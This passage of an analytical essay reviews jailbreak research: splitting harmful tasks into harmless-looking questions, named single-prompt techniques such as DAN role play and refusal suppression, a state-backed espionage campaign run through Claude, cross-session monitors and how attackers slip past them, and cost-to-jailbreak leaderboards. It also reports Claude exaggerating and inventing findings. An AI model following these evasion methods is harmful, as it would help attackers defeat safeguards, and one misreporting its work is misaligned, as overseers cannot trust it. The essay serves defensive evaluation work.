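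The larger experiment used 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas. A Qwen model that had been modified not to refuse requests turned each goal into five neutral questions. Eight other models answered each question in isolation, and the Qwen model combined each model's answers into a response to the original goal. Four judge models then compared these responses in pairs and chose the one that would be more useful in practice. A result counted only if at least three judges agreed. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to supply more useful material.

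The judges often disagreed about close contests. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three judges agreed on 80.8% of the goals, but all four agreed on only 20.5%. The combined answers were also scored from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were, and GPT-5.2 got 0.98 while the tiny Qwen3-0.6B got 0.85. If such a small model can score 0.85, either the judges were lenient or the model that combined the answers supplied much of the content, even though it was told to add nothing of its own. Liao and colleagues did not compare the results with what an attacker could get by asking directly, so the experiment ranks the models but does not show how much any of them added.

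Its most useful finding for benchmark design concerns partial refusals, in which a model declines but still gives useful information. GPT-5.2 refused outright on 1.8% of the 3,000 neutral questions and in part on 19.2%, the highest rate of partial refusal among the eight models. The publisher's chatbot, for example, might say that it can't reveal the murderer but that the reader should think about who had a key. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would credit the safeguard even though the attacker had gained another clue. A refusal protects against this kind of attack only to the extent that it withholds information. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright far more often, on 11.1% of the questions, and the judges found its combined answers less useful than those of several smaller models.

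### A spying campaign divided into tasks

These experiments show that decomposition can work, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers using it. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Its software split the operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The software kept track of the overall plan and combined the results across sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

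The case doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition, because the operators used role play too. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and Anthropic considers this the key to getting Claude to take part. Anthropic does not report how often Claude refused, or how the operation would have gone with only one of the two techniques. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its work.

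Brown and colleagues cite a less technical case that OpenAI reported, in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities had a model write their cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants make the same requests every day, so nothing in them would give the model a reason to refuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months after the spying report, adds that the campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. Liao and colleagues point out that measuring this would require private usage logs that outside researchers don't have.

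The sustained pattern of activity in the spying campaign eventually exposed the group. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Monitoring across sessions caught what refusals of individual tasks had missed, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

### Monitors that remember

A safeguard that remembers earlier conversations may see the whole task. Brown and colleagues measured how much this helps, starting with Llama Guard, a guard model that judged each prompt separately. They report AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless prompts in this test were also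 parts of questions about hazardous subjects, which made them hard to tell from the harmful ones.

The simplest way to add memory is to have a monitor read a user's most recent prompts. An attacker can defeat this by asking enough harmless questions to push the suspicious ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a model read them together. With Llama 3 70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller guard model they trained for the purpose, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the model can connect the prompts.

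Liao and colleagues propose searching past conversations for related questions. Ordinary search tools look for similar wording or subject matter, so they would not connect a question about batteries with one about motors. The researchers trained a small model to place questions near each other if they serve the same goal, then gave each new question and its nearest matches to a guard model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the guard, the system caught about 50% of harmful probes with one match and 77% with five. With five matches, 91% of its warnings were correct, but the test set contained far more harmful tasks than ordinary traffic would.

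Liao and colleagues also tested the search among ordinary questions. In a collection of 50,000 messages from real users, the closest match came from the same task about 96% of the time. This fell to about 77% when they added five similar-looking questions from other tasks for each one they searched for. Harmful tasks were harder to match than benign ones, and an attacker would have a strong incentive to choose questions that resemble common ones.

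A warning also has to come in time, which the AUC doesn't measure. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (October 2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. Some transcripts contain decomposition attacks and others contain prompt injections. Suppose the publisher's chatbot can send email and must not send anyone the unpublished last chapter. A warning at the reader's greeting would stop ordinary conversations, and a warning after the email was sent would be useless. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first warning falls between the agent's first harmful step and the point where the agent achieves the harmful goal.

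They tested 17 monitor set-ups. Those that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks, but every set-up did poorly at warning within that period. A benchmark that measured only whether the monitor ever raised an alarm would have made the set-ups look much better. The monitors could also see the whole attack in one transcript. In a cross-session attack they would first have to find the pieces, so the results probably overstate how well they would do.

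Monitoring is becoming less computationally demanding. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations at every token. When set to flag no more than 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in cybersecurity work, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that read the text. Running the classifier on one additional graphics processor reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6%. This could make it practical to check every step of a long session, although the provider would still need to connect one session with another.

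### Accounts, privacy and false alarms

Attackers can more easily evade the monitor that Brown and colleagues propose by opening several accounts, as they can with OpenAI's account monitoring. Brown and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds, since each account may need its own payment method and constantly changing accounts can itself look suspicious. They suggest that providers consider stricter identity checks, as banks do. Providers already ban accounts routinely. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. This shows that providers can find and remove such accounts, but not how many attackers opened new ones.

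Liao and colleagues' search could in principle connect questions from different accounts if the provider pooled all its users' questions. But the provider would then have to keep and search everyone's private conversations, and it might mistake unrelated questions from different people for a plot. Pooling at one company would also miss any questions the attacker asked elsewhere. Jones and colleagues' attacker uses at least two models, one of which may run on the attacker's own computer, where no provider can monitor it.

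False alarms are probably the most serious limit for a single provider. In Brown and colleagues' test, when one prompt in a hundred was harmful and the detector had to catch 90% of the harmful cases, 13% of warnings were correct with memory, compared with 1.5% without it. The problem could be worse on a real service, because attackers are rare. If 100 of a million users were attackers, a monitor that caught 90% of attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and 9,999 innocent people. A provider could review those cases more closely, but could hardly ban all the accounts. Alfano and colleagues allow 5% of harmless sessions to be flagged, and Pramod and colleagues' benchmark sets a 10% limit. Either rate would produce many more false alarms at that scale.

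### What the attacker could have found anyway

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the answers matter. If the parts of a forbidden task are ordinary facts, an attacker could look them up, and a model that refused to discuss batteries or the plots of novels would inconvenience its users without stopping attackers. Brown and colleagues built their benchmark around this objection. They argue that web searches and unrestricted open-weight models are enough for most tasks in existing safety tests. But their baseline is a small language model, not a person with a search engine, so they answer only part of the objection.

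The uplift also depends on how good the attacker's own model is. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with larger open-weight models, the help from GPT-5 shrank or disappeared in some cases. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the biology questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3-235B answered 73% either way. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but it started at 34%, partly because it refused many of the questions. An attacker could train those refusals away.

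The selection of questions makes this result less surprising. A question entered the benchmark only if three capable models agreed on the answer, and two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model, were open-weight. The benchmark therefore leaves out questions that only the best closed models can answer, where those models might give the most uplift. It cannot show whether access to the strongest models matters for an attacker who already has a good open one. Brown and colleagues reply that a closed model may still help by being faster, having better tools, or being good at something the open model is not.

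The objection is weaker when the model does the work instead of supplying facts. A web search can turn up instructions for testing a computer network, but in the spying campaign Claude ran the tests, sorted through the results and decided what to try next. To measure uplift in that case, a tester would have to compare how much the attackers achieved, and how quickly, with what they could have done using ordinary software and an open-weight agent.

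## The case for measuring the effort needed to break a deployed system

An attacker has little reason to break a model's safeguards if there is an easier way to reach the same goal. Suppose the publisher's new novel sells for \$15. If it takes about \$40 in message fees to get the murderer's name out of the chatbot, curious readers will buy the book instead, and the safeguard works well enough even though someone could break it. If it takes ten cents, the safeguard does very little. Some researchers therefore argue that the useful measure is how much money, time or skill a capable attacker needs to reliably defeat the whole system, including its filters and monitoring.

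A success rate already contains part of that number. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the attacker should expect to spend

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{c}{p}$$

If each message costs an attacker two cents, a success rate of 1% means \$2 per success, and a rate of 0.01% means \$200. A benchmark of 200 prompts would almost certainly show no failures at 0.01% or at a rate a hundred times lower, even though each success would cost the attacker a hundred times more at the lower rate.

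A single successful prompt is often not enough for an attacker, because a complicated project needs many correct answers. Testers who measure the effort needed to break a system therefore look for a universal jailbreak, a method that keeps working across different forbidden requests.

### FAR.AI's price for a reliable jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published estimates in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) of what it costs to break the safeguards of four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI attacked the models through the interfaces that the developers sell to businesses, so the attacks had to get past filters as well as refusal training.

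The test has 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half state a harmful aim openly. The other half are technical requests, which outside experts reviewed to check that nobody could easily pass them off as harmless. The experts partly disagreed about the requests on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate work overlap most.

FAR.AI listed more than 60 common jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester wrote the other 500. FAR.AI first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried the remaining candidates on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak for a model and domain if, in the end, it worked on at least 75% of the domain's 72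 requests. The first stage alone took 240,000 attacks across the four models.

Each candidate attack was a single message, in some cases with a follow-up that FAR.AI had written in advance. No attacker adapted to the replies. The leaderboard is therefore close in form to a single-prompt benchmark. It differs from the usual kind in the number of attacks it tries, in testing filters along with the model, and in checking whether the same attack works repeatedly.

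FAR.AI calculates cost in two ways. One divides the money it spent attacking a model in a domain by the number of universal jailbreaks it found there. The other estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one, by trying candidates in random order and stopping at the first that works. In slightly simplified notation, the second estimate is

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\right] \times \frac{V}{W} \times R$$

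The average price of an attempt is $\bar{c}$. The attacker quickly tests every candidate on $K_1 = 8$ requests, and the share $\bar{s}$ that pass get a full test on $K = 103$, about the number needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. $V$ is the number of candidates and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker must try $V/W$ candidates on average to find one that passes both. $R$ raises the price when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas.

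Suppose a reader has 1,500 ways of asking the publisher's chatbot for endings, and each attempt costs two cents. The quick test takes 8 attempts, and each way that passes it gets 95 more. If 5% pass, testing one way takes $8 + 0.05 \times 95 = 12.75$ attempts on average. If 15 of the 1,500 would pass both tests, the reader must try about 100 to find one, or 200 if near-copies double the search. At 200, the search costs $0.02 \times 12.75 \times 200$, or \$51.

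This price covers only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time, the work of building the tools, or new accounts if the provider bans the old ones. FAR.AI says that, for attackers without its tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but are not absolute prices.

### The spread between the four models

The table shows the estimated cost in dollars of finding one universal jailbreak. An entry of "over 14,200" means that none of the candidates worked reliably enough.

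| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 102 | over 14,200 | 136 | 164 | 206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 307 | over 14,200 | 393 | 316 | 581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 |

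FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives lower prices. Grok costs \$58 to break across all domains and \$24 in cybersecurity, and Grok and Gemini each cost under \$300 to break. These figures appear to come from the simpler calculation, the average cost per jailbreak found. The choice of calculation changes how the domains rank, since cybersecurity is Grok's cheapest domain by the average but the most expensive of its four broken domains in the table. FAR.AI also says in the announcement that the attack on Grok worked in every domain, but its technical report records no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

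The advertised spread of more than a hundredfold compares a price for Grok with a lower limit on the price for the strongest models. Using the middle value for each model in the table, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 87 times as much to break as Grok and at least 36 times as much as Gemini. The true gaps could be much larger, because the \$14,200 limit depends on the size of the search and is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing. By the rule of thumb for zero successes, 1,500 failed candidates suggest that fewer than about one in 500 candidates of that kind would work. The price limit is derived from that rate, so it does not apply to other kinds of attack.

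Plain requests would not have revealed most of this spread. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies complied. Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol one, Gemini one and Grok 15. Gemini and Sol scored the same on this test, yet FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for Sol. This is strong evidence against judging safeguards by direct requests, but not against testing with single messages, since the attacks that separated the two models were mostly single messages or short scripts.

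The test of plain requests also shows that the results depend on which layers a tester includes. Anthropic's filters stopped every plain request before Fable 5 wrote anything. OpenAI's filters stopped most of those about biology and cybersecurity but very few about chemistry, where GPT-5.6 Sol itself declined. Testing the models without their filters would have missed much of Anthropic's protection. However, the effort needed to break a system doesn't reflect how many honest users its filters turn away, so a developer could raise it by blocking whole subjects.

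The test conditions differed slightly between models. FAR.AI ran the first stage at a medium level of reasoning for Fable 5 and Sol and at a high level for Gemini and Grok. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this probably disadvantaged the two models that won. The limit on reply length also varied, from 8,192 tokens for Gemini to 128,000 for Fable 5 and Sol, but FAR.AI found possible cut-offs in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the shortest limit.

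A more serious doubt concerns the judge, a small OpenAI model that scored each reply on three criteria. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones overall and a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fail the 75% bar. They are probably not spread so evenly, because the same arithmetic gives a perfect explosives jailbreak an average of 73%, also below the bar, yet attacks on both Grok and Gemini passed in that domain. Still, the judge's misses may partly explain why the biology column is empty. FAR.AI argues that the error rates are similar enough across models to leave the ranking intact. They are similar enough for Gemini and an earlier Grok, but the checked replies from Anthropic's and OpenAI's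 models contained no successful attacks, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown.

Other tests broadly agree on the order. In August 2026 the security company F5 (2026) put Fable 5 at the top of its index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But a model with no universal jailbreak can still give in to individual attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, across 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but three judge models voted on each apparent success and confirmed some of them. Someone who needs only one answer can use an attack that FAR.AI would discard as unreliable.

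FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running a separate search against each model would have been too expensive at this scale. Smaller tests can include them. The news site AInauten describes a benchmark called Adversarial Cost to Exploit, which measures how much an autonomous attacking program spends on tokens before it breaks an AI agent. Its makers tested six inexpensive models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost \$10.21 to break on average, the next best cost \$1.15, and the other four cost less than a dollar.

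The announcement also argues that society's protection depends largely on whichever capable model is cheapest to break, because an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others. A developer that raises the cost of breaking its model from \$14,000 to \$50,000 adds little protection if a comparable model can be broken for \$100.

### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures effort by how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

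In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, said the first model took about 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so part of the 40-fold difference comes from what the testers could look up. If someone published a working attack on the second model, its time could fall from seven hours to ten minutes without any change to the model.

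The time needed to break a model also depends on what the attacker wants. Breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Because developers concentrate their defences on a few severe dangers, a single figure for a model can overstate or understate the strength of its safeguards. Across providers, the times for recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

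Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment, such as extra classifiers and special training, more than to smarter models. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, scores on a test of advanced science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Ren and colleagues had also found that general ability is less closely related to resistance to adaptive attacks than to scores on static tests.

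No public series of expert times continues through 2026 under the same conditions, but there is a later result from testing of GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before release, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model uses tools. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

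FAR.AI then found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain. Both results can be right, because OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks by then, the institute's experts could adapt, and FAR.AI tested written answers while the institute tested long tasks. But a reader who saw only the leaderboard would overestimate the model's resistance to skilled attackers.

### What developers publish

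OpenAI still reports scores on fixed prompts. In August 2025 it published GPT-5's scores on StrongREJECT, the academic benchmark, and they were similar to those of two older OpenAI models. A spokesperson told SC Media that testers had also spent about 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5. But soon after the release, at least three outside groups said they had jailbroken it.

Besides its fixed-prompt and multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran its newest automated attackers against the model. It concludes that Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer conversations and tasks. In a separate overview, OpenAI reports that on difficult requests from real use and human testers, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

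Effort figures in these documents often measure how hard the developer searched. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in units of a standard Nvidia chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That is a large search, but the total doesn't measure how long an attacker would need. A developer that searched for 5,000 hours would report the same total whether it found the first break after ten minutes or after 4,000 hours. The time to the first reliable success and the number of successes found after that would be more useful.

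Cunningham and colleagues' counts for Anthropic's classifiers come closer to measuring this effort. They work out to about 53,000 queries per successful attack on the older system and 113,000 on the newer one, though the second figure is based on only two successes. Anthropic tests its general models with both prompts related to its usage policy and multi-turn evaluations. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card says the company updated the multi-turn tests to keep up with attackers' behaviour.

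Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates another reason to test complete systems. The two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, which is for general use, has extra protection in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Any measurement of the effort needed to break Fable is specific to that configuration, and a success rate measured on Mythos would not apply to it.

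OpenAI and Anthropic no longer rely on single-prompt scores alone, but those scores remain useful for comparing one release with the next. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* points out that the StrongREJECT score fell from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.878 for its replacement, GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI acknowledged that the new model had got worse on some illicit requests.

Comparing developers is harder, because each describes its safeguards in its own terms and usually compares them with those of its own previous model. Outside tests allow some comparison. In Gray Swan's November 2026 tests, which mix single prompts with conversations, one attempt at chemical misuse had an estimated 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological misuse, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%. If attempts were independent, an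 attacker would need about 18 tries on average to get one chemical success from Neon and about 71 from Astra. Finding a universal jailbreak would normally take more effort than getting a single success.

A jailbreak that takes little effort matters less if it yields little of value. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, although it cites recent research which found that jailbroken models keep their abilities. Developers have begun to grade what an attacker gains separately. SecurityBrief UK reports that in July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Its four measures include how much capability an attacker gains and how broad the gain is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a similar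 proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, much as security teams already rate software flaws.

### What official rules require

No official rule in the United States or the European Union specifies which of these numbers a developer must publish. The 2024 Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary. It recommends red teaming and regular checks for ways around a system's safety measures, and it warns that tests before release may not match real use. It doesn't set the number of messages, a limit on attempts or a passing score.

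Article 55 of the EU AI Act is binding on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It requires them to evaluate their models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act doesn't specify whether that testing must include conversations, tasks split into parts, or timed attacks by experts. Running a list of single-prompt jailbreaks is adversarial testing in the ordinary sense, but a provider that relied on nothing else would struggle to call its testing state of the art.

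Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, acceptable methods include benchmarks, red teaming and studies of human uplift, and evaluators should match the realistic abilities of the people who might misuse the model. This comes close to requiring that effort be measured, but providers still choose the measure. FAR.AI proposes that governments go further and require its minimum standard when they buy AI systems.

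### Expensive tests with short lives

The main practical objection is cost, and another is time. Even at an assumed \$1 per GPU hour, OpenAI's automated search for GPT-5.6 would have cost \$700,000, while an ordinary benchmark needs only a few hundred or a few thousand replies. Some outside testers say in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release.

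Results also depend on who attacks. In Gray Swan's November competition, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, though some of the others may barely have tried. FAR.AI found that, on some models, its expert's choices increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The price of a jailbreak also depends on the assumed strategy. An attacker who skips the quick test and gives every candidate the full one would pay about five to eleven times as much for the same jailbreak on Grok or Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same when FAR.AI varied this and other assumptions, so the ranking is more robust than the prices.

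Tests that measure how long experts take to break a model are especially hard to repeat. Testers who have spent seven hours breaking one can't forget how they did it, and a new team would have different skills. FAR.AI's automated search is easier to rerun, but the group withholds details that could help attackers and gives the full report only to governments, developers and established researchers.

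These measurements also go out of date quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. FAR.AI sent its full findings to the developers before publication, so some of the cheap attacks on Grok and Gemini may have stopped working soon afterwards. Fable 5 had already changed before FAR.AI tested it in the week of July 13. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released the model on June 9, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic fixed the problem and restored access on July 1. A price from early June could have been far lower, and the July price didn't apply to Fable 5.1, the successor Anthropic had by September.

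## Does splitting a task work better than single-prompt techniques?

Splitting a task works better than common single-prompt techniques, such as role play, on most of the models where researchers have compared them. It is much less certain that splitting beats the best single-prompt attack. The clearest evidence that it can is Brown and colleagues' test on GPT-5, in which splitting the questions worked far better than the best jailbreak. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two worked about equally well. Later studies use newer models and more realistic tasks, but they compare split tasks with plain requests, which are easier to beat.

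### A direct comparison on older models

*Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (Srivastav and Zhang, 2025) tested decomposition and four known techniques on the same 520 goals from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. In the decomposition attack, one model played three roles. It split each request into harmless questions, answered them one at a time, and then combined the answers.

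In DAN ("Do Anything Now"), one of the four rival techniques, the model plays an AI without rules. The past-tense technique rephrases the request as a question about how people used to do it. Implicit reference breaks the request into harmless-looking aims that refer to one another. Style injection restricts how the model may write, much as refusal suppression does. The table gives the share of goals on which each attack succeeded.

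| Technique | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 18.5% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| DAN role play | 80.4% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Past tense | 87.8% | 38.8% | 75.0% |
| Implicit reference | 79.6% | 41.0% | 63.8% |
| Style injection | 73.1% | 63.5% | 71.2% |
| Decomposition | 94.6% | 93.9% | 95.4% |

Decomposition outperformed the other techniques on two of three further open-weight models and tied with DAN on the third. Its lead over the best alternative averaged just under 10 points across the three models. Five runs of the attack gave similar rates, so chance doesn't explain most of that lead.

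The tested models were already old when the paper appeared in July 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B date from 2023 and Gemma 2 from 2024. Srivastav and Zhang did not test newer reasoning models, which they note might resist the attack better.

The grading was also lenient. Another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, was told to count a reply as a successful attack if it addressed the request in any way, including through fiction or an educational explanation, and as a failure only if it was a refusal or completely unrelated. A vague summary of several harmless answers could therefore pass as a success.

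A 10-point lead is small compared with the effect of changing the judge or the number of attempts allowed. On 50 AdvBench goals, Nguyen and colleagues found that persuasive prompts succeeded 6.7% of the time according to one judge and 52.7% according to another. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led a fiction-based attack by 32 points. It trailed by 50 points after the researchers allowed each attack up to five replies per goal and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one.

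Srivastav and Zhang's attack made many more calls to the model than the single-prompt techniques did. In their published examples, it asked ten questions, so with the splitting and combining steps it needed about twelve calls for one answer. If attempts with DAN on GPT-3.5 Turbo were independent, a second attempt would raise DAN's success rate from 80.8% to about 96.3%, slightly above the splitting attack's 95.4%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but an attacker with twelve calls could also try all four single-prompt techniques three times each.

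The combining step may have worked as a single-prompt jailbreak of its own, with the harmless answers disguising the request. The model that combined the answers was the same safety-trained model that had refused the harmful request when asked directly, and its prompt included that request. In one published example, the separate answers were general and harmless, and the forbidden material appeared only in the combined reply. A useful control would have given the model the same final instructions with ten unrelated answers. If that had worked nearly as well, the splitting would have contributed little.

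### How the single-prompt techniques have aged

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested refusal suppression and several role-play prompts separately on older and newer models. They used 100 harmful goals and the HarmBench judge, and gave each technique, including the plain request, five tries per goal. Developer Mode and AIM are two other well-known characters that users have asked models to play. The table shows the share of goals each technique reached in at least one try.

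| Technique | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| Refusal suppression | 92% | 38% | 8% |
| DAN role play | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| Developer Mode role play | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM role play | 2% | 0% | 0% |

On the two newer models, the role-play prompts did worse than asking directly. Luo and Han think this is probably because developers have trained their models against these particular characters, as Anthropic seems to have done with Claude as early as 2023. Refusal suppression worked better on GPT-4o but added little on Claude Sonnet 4. On GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from March 2026, it achieved 5% of the goals in a different set of 200.

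DAN's success rates also differ between studies, which makes it hard to apply a rate from one study to another. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, Srivastav and Zhang reported a success rate of 80.8% for one try, while Luo and Han found 10.8% per try. Srivastav and Zhang's lenient judge may explain some of that gap, but on Vicuna 7B their rate was lower than Luo and Han's, at 40.6% compared with 55.6%. The goals, exact prompts and model versions may all have differed.

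Single-prompt attacks can still work. Luo and Han also tried a fixed template followed by a string of text that earlier researchers had optimized for jailbreaking. It achieved 74% of the goals on GPT-5.4 mini within 15 tries. ReNeLLM, in which a model rewrites the request and hides it inside another task, achieved 52% within 80 tries. Luo and Han had turned off the model's reasoning, which may have made it easier to attack. In pilot runs on the strongest closed models, their attacks had almost no success.

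Tests on Anthropic's larger models produced a similar ranking of techniques. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if at least four of five judges call the reply harmful. Fixed templates did worst on both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The best method was a tree search, in which an attacking model writes many versions of a prompt and develops the promising ones. It succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts, depending on the model. Persuasion without search succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 but 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1, so a newer model is not always harder to persuade.

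Role play can still be the strongest simple technique where developers have not trained against it. *SHAPE* (2026) covers AI tutors that should help students learn without giving them the answers. In its preliminary test on GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, role play was generally more effective than encoding the request, restricting the wording of the reply, or dictating its first words. Role play and other templates also beat direct orders to override instructions in the October 2026 MLCommons results.

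People who attack models by hand usually combine these techniques. In the human red-teaming conversations that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, role play was the most common technique in combined attacks, appearing 331 times. Attacks that dictated how the reply should begin succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for conversations that used no recognized technique. The participants chose their own techniques, so the more skilled ones may have preferred those that worked. Even so, comparing decomposition with one famous role-play prompt is clearly a weak test of whether it works better than single-prompt techniques.

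### Seven agents and 253 tasks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, which tests decomposition on AI agents. Its 253 harmful tasks take place in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat system. Success means changing something in that environment, so a judge doesn't have to decide whether text would be useful to an attacker. About three quarters of the checks are fixed rules, such as whether a file exists. GPT-4o judged the rest, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample. A task counts as a full success only if it passes every check.

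Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to be easy to split. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, and filled them in with specific actions. GPT-4o then divided each harmful task into three to nine subtasks, six on average, using the task and a description of the environment but not the original diagram.

The researchers gave the agent either the whole task in one prompt or the subtasks one after another. They cleared the conversation after each subtask, to imitate an attacker who uses a different account each time, but kept the agent's changes to files and databases. Suppose the publisher's chatbot could work with files. It might save a list of the suspects' alibis in one subtask and, in a later one, cross off everyone who had left the house by ten, without any record of why someone wanted the list.

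To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers gave all 1,522 of them to three guard models, one at a time and without the rest of the task. The guard models labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them as safe, so each model flagged roughly 40 to 55. Even if each flagged subtask belonged to a different task, about 200 of the 253 tasks would have had none flagged. Filters of this kind would therefore miss most of the subtasks, but a careful person who knew the company might still find them suspicious.

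| Agent | Refused whole task | Refused a subtask | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
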